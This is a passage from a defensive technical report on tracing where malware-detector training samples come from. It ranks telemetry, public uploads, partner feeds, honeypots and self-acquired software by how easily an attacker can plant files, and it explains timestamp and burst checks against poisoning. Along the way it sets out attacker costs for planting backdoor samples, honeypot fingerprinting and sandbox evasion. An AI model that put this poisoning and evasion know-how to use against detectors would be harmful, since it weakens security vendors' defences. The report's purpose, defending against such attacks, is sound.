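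A partner that refuses to say exactly where a file came from may only be protecting its customers, so the vendor can ask for less. It only needs to know whether the source was an aggregator, another company, a honeypot or a customer, and to have a code that stays the same for each submitter. The vendor can also compare arrival times. If 9,400 of the last 10,000 files from Partner D were on the aggregator before Partner D sent them, its next untraced file probably came from the aggregator, although some of the 9,400 may be widespread malware that Partner D found independently. In new contracts, the vendor can make a statement of origin a condition of sharing, as Microsoft did in 2013.

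Official guidance can mislead an antimalware vendor that applies it literally. The US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* suggests relying on consensus for data collected from the web. For example, a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, because an attacker would have to corrupt many sites. In malware sharing, a single upload can appear in many feeds without further effort by the attacker, so the vendor has to count a sample's origins rather than the feeds it appears in.

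Independent origins rule out copying between companies, but they don't prove that different people were involved. An attacker with five accounts can upload the same file five times, and each upload would count as a separate origin.

### What VirusTotal tells its subscribers

A vendor that takes files from VirusTotal depends on it for most of this information. For each submission, premium users can see the city, country, date, file name, submission method and a short code called a source key, according to VirusTotal's *File submissions*. In the documentation's example, someone submitted a wallpaper installer from Paris through the API on 1 July 2020, and the source key was f89ef1ec. If a submitter's key stays the same across submissions, a vendor can group that submitter's files without knowing who submitted them.

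VirusTotal records how many times each file was submitted and how many distinct sources submitted it. The number of sources is closer to the number of origins, but it can still be too high. If one company privately shares a file with another and both upload it, VirusTotal counts two sources for one discovery.

VirusTotal subscribers can search by the region of a file's first submitter and filter by tags that describe where the file has appeared. VirusTotal's *File search modifiers* lists tags for files that a honeypot caught, files that belong to a trusted developer's catalogue, and files in the National Software Reference Library, a US government collection of known software. Another tag marks any file submitted through Tor at least once. That tag would have applied to the altered files that Microsoft received in 2013, but a single submission by a privacy-minded user can also add it to a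 popular program.

VirusTotal's *When is an analysis included in the feeds?* explains that a file gets a new feed entry every time VirusTotal analyses it again, and that some entries have no submitter because no outside user sent the file on that occasion. A vendor that counted feed entries as sightings could mistake ten rescans of one file for ten arrivals.

None of these fields contains the submitter's name. VirusTotal's *User who submitted the analysis* documentation describes how to look up the account behind an analysis, but its example is a private analysis, so it doesn't show that subscribers can identify strangers who upload to the public service. The country is also weak evidence, because an attacker can route an upload through another country.

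### What public data sets disclose

Researchers who train on public data sets usually know even less about where their samples came from. BODMAS is a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows programs. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues (2021) took both from the internal database of a security company, Blue Hexagon, choosing the malware at random each month. They do not say how the company obtained the files. The table compares the information published about each file in the three data sets.

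| Field | EMBER2024 | SOREL-20M | BODMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 | SHA-256 | SHA-256 |
| Channel | VirusTotal for every file | Not given | Not given |
| Submitter | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Times | First submission and latest scan | First and last seen | First seen |
| Parent archive or installer | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Evidence for the label | Share of engines that detected the file | Number of detections | Not given |
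| Value for finding near-duplicates | TLSH | Not given | Not given |

All three publish a label for each file, but not which engines or analysts supplied it. Harang and Rudd say their labels come from multiple sources, but don't list the sources for individual files. In BODMAS, analysts labelled about 1% of the malware (roughly 570 programs) by hand. These are probably the most reliable labels in the collection, but users can't pick them out because the metadata file described on the project's page, *BODMAS Malware Dataset*, gives only each program's hash, time of first appearance and malware family.

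Discarding near-duplicates, as Joyce and colleagues did, improves a benchmark but removes the evidence that a program arrived in many slightly different versions. A vendor that removes duplicates should keep the hashes and sighting records of the discarded files, even if it never trains on them.

The published metadata has too few fields to test whether weighting samples by source helps a malware detector. EMBER2024's samples came through one channel, and the other two data sets don't identify theirs. A researcher with premium VirusTotal access could look up the hashes and recover some of the submission history, but not how Sophos, ReversingLabs or Blue Hexagon obtained a file.

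### Keeping the record trustworthy

A provenance record is of little use after an attack if the attacker, or an employee hiding a mistake, could have changed it. NSA recommends a cryptographically signed database with an append-only ledger of changes, so that no single party can alter the data undetected. A correction is added to the ledger as a new entry, and the old entry stays. If Partner C first says it got a file from a customer and later says the file came from Partner A, the vendor keeps both statements with their dates.

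A Merkle tree can make such a log tamper-evident. The vendor hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then keeps pairing and hashing the results until a single hash, called the root, is left. A change to any entry changes the root. With 100 million entries, the tree has 27 levels, so the vendor can use 27 hashes, or 864 bytes, to prove that the tree contains a given entry without revealing the others.

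*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, describes a shift from editable logs to structures of this kind. Some designs put the data, preparation scripts, settings and trained model under one root and store the root on a distributed ledger. A malware vendor probably doesn't need a ledger, but it does need a copy of the root that its own staff can't replace, which an outside auditor could hold. Otherwise, an employee with enough access could change an entry, recompute the tree and substitute the new root.

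The manifest of each training set needs similar protection. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a scheme for language models that would also work for malware detectors. The developer signs a statement that identifies the data by version and hash, along with the code, software environment, settings and random seeds. The statement is tied to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach it to a different one. The scheme uses Sigstore, a signing system that checks the signer's identity through a login and records identities and signatures in a log that others can consult (*Sentry*, 2025). *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends adding the hash of the training data to an append-only log before training starts, which prevents anyone from rewriting the manifest afterwards.

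The vendor also has to freeze each version of the data set. Labels change as engines rescan files, so repeating June's training run in October with the current database would combine June's files with October's labels and produce a different model. The simplest way to fix a version is to keep it in a dated folder, and SOREL-20M's files are in one dated 9 December 2020. The review of production systems describes a more elaborate example, LIFEDATA, which uses the version-control tools Git and DVC to save the data with its annotations and information about the annotators.

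NSA recommends that an organisation sign a data set when taking it in, and that anyone who revises the data sign the revision. Each lasting change to an item should become a new entry with a description of the change. When a training run opens the database, the system should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database. NSA also recommends checking the metadata for completeness and consistency before training.

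The NSA tells organisations to verify, as far as possible, that incoming data contains no malicious material, and not to store suspicious data. An anti-malware vendor needs to adapt this advice because it collects malicious files on purpose, and deleting every suspicious file would destroy the evidence of an attack. It should keep suspicious files out of training but retain them and their records.

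Deletion is a problem for any append-only system, and NSA accepts that organisations may need to remove old material. For example, a customer might ask a vendor to delete a confidential program. The vendor can delete the file and keep an entry with its hash, the date and the reason, but may then be unable to reproduce the models it trained on that file.

### When an intact record is false

Suppose Partner D signs a statement that it found the disk-cleaning utility on a customer's machine, when it really took the file from the aggregator. The vendor logs the statement and includes it in a Merkle tree. Every later check will succeed even though the statement is false, because hashes and signatures prove only who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. The vendor needs other evidence to find out whether the statement was true when written.

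NSA makes a similar point about content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to images and other media. It quotes a passage saying that the metadata alone cannot show whether the content is true, but helps people judge whether the content is authentic. NSA also advises buyers of data to consider requiring formal certification that the supplier's systems are free from known compromised data. This certificate covers only what the supplier knows, so a supplier fooled by an anonymous uploader can sign it honestly.

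Baracaldo and colleagues assume that nobody can forge provenance records. They argue that some fields are reliable even without special protection. For instance, a social network knows which account posted a message, though somebody may have hacked the account. Similarly, a malware vendor can reliably record which partner's connection delivered a file and when, but it depends on the partner for the file's earlier history. Details inside the file are even less reliable. For example, VirusTotal warns that malware authors can fake a program's creation date.

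A vendor can test some of a partner's statements. If Partner D says it found a file on a customer's machine on 1 March, the vendor can ask for the device code and check whether the same device has supplied other files over a plausible period. The vendor could also upload a unique, harmless program to the aggregator and see whether Partner D delivers it and claims it came from a customer. A vendor that does this should tell the aggregator and withdraw the program afterwards, because similar experiments have left false detections in other companies' products.

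### After an attack

Suppose a vendor learns in October that an attacker has been planting files in Partner C's feed since 1 June. The feed delivered 1.2 million different files in that time. The vendor traces their sightings and finds that 850,000 of them also have an origin that doesn't involve Partner C. It removes the other 350,000, which make up 0.35% of a training set of 100 million.

The 850,000 files can stay for now, but some of their labels may depend on Partner C. If the vendor requires five detections to label a file as malware, a file with exactly five no longer qualifies if one of them came from Partner C. Because the record shows who gave each label, the vendor can recalculate these labels without reviewing every file by hand. It should also search the near-duplicate clusters of the removed files for variants that came through other channels, since the attacker may have used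 more than one.

Next, the vendor searches its manifests and finds that model versions 12 to 15 used files from the feed after 1 June, while version 11 did not. It can temporarily put version 11 back into service, although it will miss more of the newest malware. NSA warns that bad data can also compromise models built on an affected one. For a malware vendor, that includes any model trained on labels that versions 12 to 15 produced. The vendor should also check whether files from the feed were in the validation set it used to choose the alarm threshold.

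To replace version 15, the vendor retrains on the same frozen data without the suspect files, using the corrected labels and the same code and settings. Comparing the two models can help explain the attack. If a group of malicious programs scores as benign under version 15 and as malicious under the new model, the attacker may have been trying to protect those programs. Without the frozen data, the vendor couldn't tell whether the difference came from the planted files or from other changes in the data.

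Customers may want proof that the new model was trained without the suspect files. *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a method for proving that a given item was not used in training, by checking randomly chosen parts of the process instead of all of it. Such a proof can only cover the items that the vendor names. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that cryptographic methods depend on exact matches, because a slightly changed text has a very different hash. The same is true of a slightly changed program, so the vendor would have to list the variants too.

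All of this assumes the vendor knows which source was corrupt. If it knows only that a model behaves strangely, it can group samples by source and compare models trained with and without each group. This comparison is the basis of Baracaldo and colleagues' method for catching poisoned data before a model ships. It works less well against an attacker who spreads files thinly over many sources, because removing any one source changes little.

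## Ranking the sources by how hard they are to corrupt

An attacker who wants to plant files in many sources has to get into each one, and some are much harder than others. A vendor can rank its sources by asking the same questions about each: who can insert a file, how much money or effort that takes, what identifying information comes with the file, what the source covers, and how good its labels are.

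Sources of malware and goodware need separate rankings, because files planted among the malware samples cause false alarms, while files planted among the goodware make the detector miss malware.

### Telemetry

Telemetry is less safe than it looks because it comes from customers, and almost anyone can become one. Microsoft's antivirus product comes with Windows, and several competitors offer free versions or trials. An attacker can install the product on their own machine and feed it files. In 2013, Batchelder and Jia listed fake telemetry as a way to poison a file's reputation, although Microsoft had found none in the reports it received through Tor.

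Every report comes from a device, so the main protection is that a vendor can limit how much each device contributes. Suppose an attacker wants to plant 6,000 files, as in the clean-label backdoor described earlier. Without limits, one machine could supply them all. If the vendor trains on a file only after three devices have reported it, and takes at most ten new files a month from any device, the attacker needs 18,000 reports, which would take 300 machines six months. At $5 a month per virtual machine, that costs $9,000 before any licence fees.

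A criminal group could afford to pose as 300 new customers, but 300 near-identical machines are easier to notice than an anonymous uploader. The vendor can also raise the cost by counting only devices that have been registered for a year. However, an attacker who already controls customers' infected machines pays almost nothing, and those machines have ordinary histories.

Requiring a file to appear on three devices also hurts the vendor, because it excludes at least the 94% of files in antivirus telemetry that appear on a single device. The excluded files include most of the in-house and unusual software that makes telemetry valuable. Among these rare files, benign ones outnumber malicious ones by 80 to 1, according to earlier research that van Liebergen and colleagues cite. Since most files appear on only one device, a planted file that does the same looks normal.

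#### What telemetry covers

In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much a vendor loses by training on sandbox recordings instead of recordings from its customers' machines. They studied detectors that judge a program by its behaviour when it runs, and trained some on sandbox recordings and others on recordings an antivirus vendor made on customers' machines in over 100 countries in 2018. The table gives the results of standard training methods at a threshold of one false alarm per hundred benign programs.

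| Training recordings | Test recordings | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Customers' machines | about 17% |
| Customers' machines | Customers' machines | about 49% |

Part of the drop from 95% to 17% comes from the mix of files. On a customer's machine, the product's other checks deal with the easy files first, so the behaviour detector gets the hard ones. When the researchers gave the sandbox test a similar mix, detection fell to about 60%. Programs also behave differently from one machine to another, and some malware does nothing malicious when it detects a sandbox. The researchers adapted training methods to these problems, but this raised the two lower results only slightly, to about 22% and 52%.

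The customer data contained only about 900 malicious programs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Differences in behaviour also wouldn't affect a detector that reads files without running them. But it would still need examples of the software customers run, and public collections have few of them. Kaya and colleagues found less than 10% of the programs from customers' machines in public sources, and most of those were malware.

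#### How good its labels are

Few outsiders have seen the files from customers' machines, so there is little outside evidence about them. For training, Kaya and colleagues looked for VirusTotal verdicts from before their cut-off date and found them for every file in the sandbox set but only about 24% of the customers' files. The verdicts on customers' files were also less clear. In the test data, 27.7% of these files had between 1 and 19 detections, compared with 15.9% of the sandbox files.

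The vendor's own alerts don't solve this problem, because they identify only malware the product already recognises. A detector trained on them alone would learn to repeat the product's mistakes.

#### Limits on collecting customers' files

Kaya and colleagues say that a vendor needs the technical infrastructure, enough users, and a permissive user agreement to collect recordings from customers' machines. In the telemetry that van Liebergen and colleagues studied, customers had opted in and the devices were anonymous.

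These protections also make provenance controls harder to apply. Letting customers opt in biases the sample, because a bank or hospital with confidential in-house software has good reason to refuse. The vendor may therefore have no examples of the programs its detector is most likely to flag by mistake. If the vendor removes device identifiers completely, it can't count devices or limit what each one contributes. The keyed codes described in the previous section avoid this problem, but they still let the vendor link one device's reports over time, so the user agreement should cover that linking.

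Governments can also cut off telemetry. The Internet Governance Project's *Beyond Borders* (2026) describes an alleged Chinese ban in January 2026 on security software from more than a dozen US and Israeli companies, including Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The stated concern was that the software could send confidential information abroad. A vendor that loses its customers in a country has to get that country's files from uploads and partners, which are easier to corrupt.

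### Public uploads

Uploading a file to an aggregator takes minutes and costs nothing. The aggregator identifies the uploader only by a submitter code and a country, and an attacker can change both by opening new accounts and rerouting connections.

In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to files that strangers submit to security services. They wrote harmless programs that imitated a keylogger and contacted the researchers' servers whenever somebody ran them. They submitted these programs through web portals to 30 antivirus companies, sandbox services and intelligence platforms. Besides the well-known services, they looked for free ones that let people register without a human check. Two thirds of the programs were eventually run, nearly all of them for the first time within half an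 hour. Running a file is usually the first step in automated analysis, but it doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the file.

#### Uploaded malware and malware on real machines

Public uploads contain far more malware than telemetry does, but it is mostly different malware. Van Liebergen and colleagues found that, over a year, only 1.2% of the files in VirusTotal's feed with at least four detections, or 2.2 million files, also appeared in the vendor's telemetry. The telemetry came only from Windows machines, but this explains little of the low overlap because Windows programs made up two thirds of the feed.

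Many files on customers' machines never reach VirusTotal either. Of a million files that the vendor had detected as malicious but that had not appeared in the feed, 89% had never been submitted.

The most common malware families also differed. On customers' machines, the top ten were all potentially unwanted programs, such as installers that bundle advertising software. In the feed, most of the top Windows families were worms and viruses, which produce huge numbers of variants. A vendor that trained on uploaded malware only after seeing it in telemetry would lose almost 99% of the uploaded malware. But if it trained on uploads alone, it would learn much more about worms than about what its customers encounter.

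Some uploaded malware has never been used against anyone. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples linked to AI. The samples came from Unit 42's own sandbox reports, VirusTotal and published research. Its broad definition included both ransomware run by a language model and cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in their file names.

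Unit 42 then looked up the samples' hashes in telemetry from machines running the company's endpoint product between December 2024 and June 2025, excluding test customers. It found 12 of the 405, or 3%. Between 15 and 20 appeared in a year of separate records of files that firewalls and endpoints had sent for analysis. Researchers' demonstrations were the largest group among the remaining samples. Others came from organisations testing their own defences, or were ordinary malware that used an AI company's name as bait.

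The true share used in attacks is probably higher than 3%. A hash lookup misses even slightly altered versions of a file. The telemetry covers only one company's customers and ended 14 months before publication, so it could not include samples created later. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest, since the report credits the company's products with blocking every sample sent to a customer. AI-linked malware attracts researchers, so ordinary malware may include fewer demonstrations.

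Even so, the count is a reason not to assume that a file in a public collection was part of a real attack, or that a file missing from telemetry was planted. Upload records can help to tell these cases apart. Unit 42 found that many demonstrations were uploaded once, by a research organisation, while in security tests one organisation often uploaded the same file several times within a short period.

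#### Labels on uploaded files

Most uploads get a clear detection count on the first scan. In the month when van Liebergen and colleagues collected every report, 53% of new files had no detections, 41% had at least four, and the remaining 6% had one to three.

Even a high detection count can be wrong. Galloway and colleagues compressed and encrypted WinRAR, a popular and legitimate file compression program. Between 31 and 40 of VirusTotal's 72 engines flagged the result, depending on where they submitted it. The researchers concluded that the engines were reacting to the unusual packaging. A vendor that labels a file malware at five detections would have mislabelled the program, even though nobody had copied a detection fragment from real malware into it.

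Uploads are a poor source of goodware even when nobody is attacking. People tend to upload files that worry them, and van Liebergen and colleagues suggest that contributors may hold back known benign files because they are more likely to contain private data. The benign files that do get uploaded are therefore a skewed sample, and anyone can add to it.

### Partner feeds

A partner feed comes with a company's name and a contract, so the vendor knows whom to blame for bad files, but neither identifies who made them. If the partner collects files from a public aggregator, an attacker can get a file into the feed just by uploading it there.

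Galloway and colleagues traced this with programs that dropped new copies of themselves, each carrying a record of the machines on which earlier copies had run. Files submitted to one intelligence platform reached 37 other groups of machines, each probably belonging to a different organisation. One antivirus company regularly passed the files it received to another large platform. In one case, an organisation on a German network obtained a dropped copy from a platform, ran it and sent the next copy back.

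Each copy differed slightly and so had a new hash. A vendor that compared only hashes would have mistaken the returning file for a new discovery. The record of a file's parent matters for this reason, but the researchers found that it often gets lost as files move between companies.

Most of the companies tested did not share files at all. Only about one in six submissions led to sharing, and antivirus companies mostly received files without passing them on. A vendor therefore can't assume that a partner's feed consists of re-shared uploads, and has to check where each partner's files come from.

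#### What feeds add to each other

In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues compared eight feeds of malicious file hashes that they had collected between December 2017 and July 2018. Most pairs of feeds had about 1% or less of their hashes in common. The largest feed came from Facebook ThreatExchange, a closed platform where hundreds of companies shared data. It listed 944,257 hashes, and more than 99.99% of them appeared in none of the other seven feeds.

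Paid intelligence sources can also overlap very little. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites research by Bouwman and colleagues, who found that two leading vendors' data on the threat actors they tracked overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0%.

Because the feeds overlap little, each can add something, but a vendor can rarely use one to confirm another. The low overlap also means that if four partners send the same obscure file in one week, they probably got it from a common source, unless the malware is spreading widely.

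The feeds also differed in how well their labels agreed with antivirus engines. VirusTotal showed at least one detection for 99.94% of the files in one feed from a paid aggregator. In a random sample of 80,000 hashes from the Facebook feed, only 12% had a detection, 50% were on VirusTotal with no detections, and 37% were not on VirusTotal. Li and colleagues suggest that Facebook faced threats that other companies rarely saw, such as malicious browser extensions.

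That may be right, but more than a thousand hashes in the Facebook feed, about 0.1%, belonged to known software. The researchers found several known programs in the feeds, including the Windows calculator and versions of Microsoft Office. The data are from 2018, so these feeds may be quite different now, but the range is still a good reason to rank each partner separately.

#### Vetting contributors

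Some sharing groups have formal membership rules, while others rely on personal trust. Access to analysis services also varies. Galloway and colleagues considered the 18 sandboxes that VirusTotal uses but could not submit files directly to any of them, because each one required a commercial licence or a trial approved by the sales team, or was closed to the public.

Checking new members keeps strangers out of a sharing group, but an honest member can still pass on a stranger's file. The altered files that reached AV-TEST in 2013 came through vendors it trusted. Before joining a group, a vendor should therefore ask how the group checks new members, whether members have to state where they got each file, and whether the group tells everyone else when it finds that a member's files were corrupt. A group that vets its members carefully but doesn't record where files came from deserves only a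 little more trust than a public upload site.

### Honeypots

A honeypot has to accept whatever an intruder leaves, so anyone who finds it can easily insert a file. The only identity attached to the file is a network address, which may belong to someone else's infected machine.

Honeypots are too easy to find. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypot research, reports that 20 signatures for the default responses of open-source honeypots were enough to locate over 19,000 of them on the internet. *Rouxii* (2026) cites a census of about 150,000 industrial control devices that appeared to be exposed online. Roughly one in five was a honeypot or otherwise anomalous.

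Some honeypots can be recognised from their network traffic. According to *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025), a honeypot may advertise one operating system but respond like another, or pause noticeably while it starts up for a new visitor. A honeypot that runs a real operating system and real applications is much harder to recognise, but takes more resources to run safely.

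Criminals keep track of defenders' machines. Galloway and colleagues found 874 files uploaded to VirusTotal within 90 days that contained network addresses used by security companies' sandboxes. Such an address suggests that the program checks where it is running and stops if it recognises a sandbox. Some malware takes its addresses from a list on the code-sharing site GitHub, and several addresses on that list had been in use for about two years. A vendor that leaves a honeypot at the same address for years risks having it recognised too.

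An attacker who recognises a honeypot will usually leave, so the vendor misses the more careful attackers. *Rouxii* looks at the case where the attacker stays and attacks the honeypot itself. The simplest such attack on training data would be to leave harmless programs behind in the hope that the vendor labels them as malware. But the attacker usually can't tell which company runs a particular honeypot, so attacking one vendor might mean planting files in many honeypots.

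Honeypots have no user, so they also miss malware that a person has to install, such as advertising software bundled with a free video player. This kind of malware makes up much of what is on customers' machines, where potentially unwanted programs dominate.

Labels for files captured by honeypots are good but not perfect, because intruders use ordinary administration tools as well as malware. The vendor should therefore compare every captured file with its collection of known goodware before labelling it. If the vendor also never takes goodware from honeypots, nobody can use a honeypot to plant malware with a benign label.

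### Software the vendor acquires itself

When a vendor downloads a program directly from its developer, an attacker can interfere only by being the developer or breaking into the developer's systems. A reviewed store or community repository is easier to enter because anyone can submit a program, but each submission needs an account and has to pass review. Planting 6,000 different programs this way would take far more work than uploading 6,000 files to an aggregator. An attacker could publish many versions of a few programs, but a vendor that limits near-duplicates would use only a small number of them.

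Software from these sources often has a digital signature that identifies its publisher, and the vendor should check that the publisher is the expected one. A signature alone proves little. The sample that Unit 42 encountered most often, a fake recipe app that appeared at more than 50 organisations, was signed with a certificate issued to Global Tech Allies Ltd. and since revoked. Another sample posed as a Dropbox installer, and its signature named Dropbox, Inc. as the publisher. Signatures are also too rare to help much with uploads, since only 3.7% of the Windows programs that van Liebergen and colleagues studied in VirusTotal's feed had one.

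These labels are the best available for goodware, but they don't cover companies' in-house programs. Relying on well-known software can also make a detector look better than it is. Kaya and colleagues criticise an earlier study that took its benign programs from a trusted repository and used malware of which 93% had at least 20 detections. Both classes were unusually easy to recognise, so the results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on uncommon software or new malware.

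### Comparing and ranking the sources

| Source | Who can insert a file | Cost to the attacker | Identity attached | Main gap in coverage | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Anyone who installs the product | Low for one device, thousands of dollars if the vendor sets limits | Device, and sometimes a paying customer | Customers who refuse to share | Little outside evidence |
| Public uploads | Anyone | Almost nothing | Submitter code and country | Most malware on customers' machines, and private software | Plentiful but easy to manipulate |
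| Partner feeds | The partner, and anyone who can reach its sources | That of the partner's weakest source | The partner's name | Varies by partner | From excellent to very poor |
| Honeypots | Anyone who finds one | Almost nothing, plus the search | Network address | Malware that users install, and careful attackers | Good for malware |
| Self-acquired software | Developers, and anyone who passes the review or breaks in | High | Developer account and often a signature | In-house and rare software | Best for goodware |

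The ranking below splits telemetry in two because it is much harder to plant a file on several long-standing customers' machines than on one new machine. Self-acquired software appears only under goodware because it yields almost no malware.

| Rank | For malware | For goodware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telemetry from several established, unrelated customers | Software directly from its developer |
| 2 | The vendor's own honeypots | Software from a reviewed store or repository |
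| 3 | Telemetry from a single or new device | Telemetry from several established, unrelated customers |
| 4 | Public uploads | Telemetry from a single or new device |
| 5 | | Public uploads |
| Do not use | | Honeypots |

A file from a partner should rank one place below the source where the partner found it, because the vendor has to take the partner's word for the origin. If the partner won't identify the source, the file should rank with public uploads. A file with several independent origins can take the rank of the highest one. For example, an uploaded program that later appears on the machines of several established customers can move up to the rank of customer files.

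The order of the second and third sources for malware is debatable. Planting a file is easy in both. Honeypots rank second here because their labels are better and the vendor can catch the most obvious attack by checking for known goodware. A vendor with easily recognised honeypots and mostly corporate customers could reasonably reverse the two.

For goodware, the hardest source to weight is telemetry from single devices. It ranks low because an attacker needs only one machine to plant a file, yet it holds most of the unusual software that the higher-ranked sources lack. If the vendor leaves it out, the detector will raise more false alarms on that software, but if the vendor trusts it fully, an attacker can easily add a backdoor pattern.

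The vendor can't discard its lowest-ranked malware either. VirusTotal's feed held several times as much detected malware as the telemetry van Liebergen and colleagues compared it with, so a vendor without public uploads would lose most of its malware. Giving low-ranked files less weight in training makes more sense, and that requires turning the ranks into numbers.

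## Checking when a sample was first seen

Before turning those ranks into numbers, a vendor can also check each sample's dates. One file from an anonymous upload site may have been in circulation for three years, while another from the same site arrived yesterday with 400 near-copies. But a Windows program can have several dates attached to it, and whoever made the file wrote some of them.

### Four clocks

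The compile time is a field in the header of every Windows program. It is meant to record when the linker, the tool that assembles the finished program, produced the file. Anyone who can edit the file can set this field to any date.

Honest developers don't always put a date in the timestamp field either. Microsoft's *Why are the module timestamps in Windows 10 so nonsensical?* (2018) explains that Windows 10 system files carry a hash of their contents in this field. Microsoft wanted reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces an identical file, and a real build time would make every build different. It used the existing field for the hash because earlier versions of Windows would ignore a new one, according to Microsoft's *Instead of putting a hash in the Portable Executable timestamp field* (2024). Other developers omit the date, and the Debian Wiki describes a linker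 setting for this.

The compile-time field holds a 32-bit count of seconds since the start of 1970, which runs out in 2106. If hashes are spread evenly over that range, about 58% look like dates after December 2026. Only about a quarter fall between 1993, when Microsoft introduced the file format, and today. A vendor that treated every future compile time as a sign of tampering would flag more than half of the files that store a hash in this field, including parts of Windows.

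The code-signing timestamp is harder to fake. A developer who signs a program can ask a timestamping authority, a separate organisation, to add a signed statement of the time. This proves that the signed content existed at that moment. An attacker can't backdate the statement without compromising the authority, but can sign the file long after finishing it or leave the timestamp out. If the signer set the time without an authority, it is no more reliable than a compile time.

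The other two dates come from observers. The aggregator records when somebody first submitted the file, and the vendor records when it first received or saw the file. An attacker can choose when to send a file but can't make either of them record a false date.

| Clock | Who writes it | Can an attacker make a file look older? | Can an attacker make a file look newer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile time | Whoever builds or edits the file | Yes | Yes |
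| Code-signing timestamp | The timestamping authority | No | Yes, by signing late |
| First submission | The aggregator | No | Yes, by uploading late or changing a byte |
| First sighting | The vendor | No | Yes, by sending it late or changing a byte |

Observers identify files by hash, so a ten-year-old program counts as new once a single byte is changed. The last three clocks can therefore date a file too late, but not too early, as long as the organisations behind them are honest and competent. The earliest of the three dates is the best estimate of the file's age.

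### Impossible sequences

The easiest check is to look for dates that can't all be true. Here is the record of a signed PDF converter that Partner D, the evasive supplier from the earlier examples, might deliver.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Partner D says it found the file on a customer's machine | 1 March |
| Code-signing timestamp | 9 March |
| First submission to the aggregator | 10 March |
| Vendor receives the file from Partner D | 12 March |
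| Compile time | 20 August of the same year |

The compile time is five months after the file arrived, so it can't be a real date, but that means little because the value may be a hash. The other contradiction is more serious. The file's hash covers its signature, so Partner D can't have found this exact file eight days before the authority timestamped it. Partner D may have a wrong clock, may have confused the file with an earlier unsigned version, or may have made a false statement. The vendor should ask Partner D and compare the dates on its other files.

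A contradiction between two dates is generally a reason to doubt the less reliable one. It is grounds for suspecting the file itself only if an honest developer would have no reason to write the false date.

The same dates are riskier as inputs to the detector. Joyce and colleagues introduced a feature format that includes the date of the newest certificate in a program's signature, and the difference between that date and the compile time. These features may help the detector recognise ordinary malware, but they also give an attacker more values to manipulate. Dolejš and colleagues set timestamps to zero before training so that the model couldn't rely on them. A vendor can do this and still keep the original dates in the provenance record.

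### Files that no customer has

The next check is whether any customer's machine has reported the file. This takes only a hash lookup in telemetry.

A single file's absence from customers' machines is almost no evidence that it was crafted. The crafted files that Microsoft received in 2013 never turned up in real use, but most genuine malware uploads don't either, since only 1.2% of the detected files in VirusTotal's feed appeared in one vendor's telemetry over a year. Absence is stronger evidence when a whole group of files is missing. If each of 300 unrelated malicious files has a 1.2% chance of appearing on a customer's machine, the chance that none of them does is 0.988^300, or about 2.7%. For 1,000 files, it is less than one in 100,000.

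Real uploads are often related, though. If 250 of the 300 files are variants of one worm that never reached the vendor's customers, their absence counts as one observation, not 250. The vendor should count clusters of near-duplicates instead of files. It also needs a separate expected rate for goodware, which it can measure on past uploads whose labels have not needed correction.

The order of the sightings also helps. Van Liebergen and colleagues found that samples reached VirusTotal a median of 4.4 hours after they appeared on users' devices. Other files are on VirusTotal for weeks before any machine reports them. But this is also common for real malware, because its developers often upload unfinished versions to see whether antivirus engines detect them.

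As when ranking telemetry, the vendor should count only established, unrelated devices.

### Sudden bursts of similar files

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a US research non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples of it had reached a popular sharing platform within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, code that was between 74% and 98% similar, and the same compile time. Somebody had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce mutated versions of one original. Some of the variants wouldn't run, but they still got the family's label.

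The shared compile time is a useful clue. A criminal group that keeps developing its ransomware recompiles it for every release, so the compile times should differ. Many different files with the same compile time suggest that somebody compiled the program once and then altered the result. A more careful sender would have removed this clue by changing the field.

The variants that didn't run are harder to explain as ordinary crime, because they couldn't encrypt anybody's files. Running a few samples from each burst in a sandbox would help find such variants, although some genuine malware doesn't run there and some samples are just damaged.

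MITRE lists the actor as unknown and doesn't report that any vendor trained on the files or that any detector got worse. The case is therefore evidence that somebody flooded a sharing platform with mutated samples, but not that the samples poisoned a model. The sender may only have wanted to see how antivirus engines reacted.

#### How to detect a burst

A vendor can count the new files in each near-duplicate cluster every day and compare the count with the cluster's history. Suppose a ransomware family's cluster normally gains 12 new files a day and never gained more than 90 in a day over the past year. Then 1,400 arrive in one day. If they come from 900 submitters in 40 countries, and customers' machines are reporting them too, this is probably an outbreak. If they come from three submitter codes and no customer has them, it is more likely that one person made them with a mutation tool.

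The comparison with the cluster's own history matters because many harmless bursts look similar. A company may release a program in 40 languages on one morning. Programs made with the same installer kit often share a compile time because the kit supplies a ready-made front section. Several old versions of the Delphi compiler wrote the same date in June 1992 into every program. A shared compile time is therefore worth noting only within a cluster of similar files whose dates varied before.

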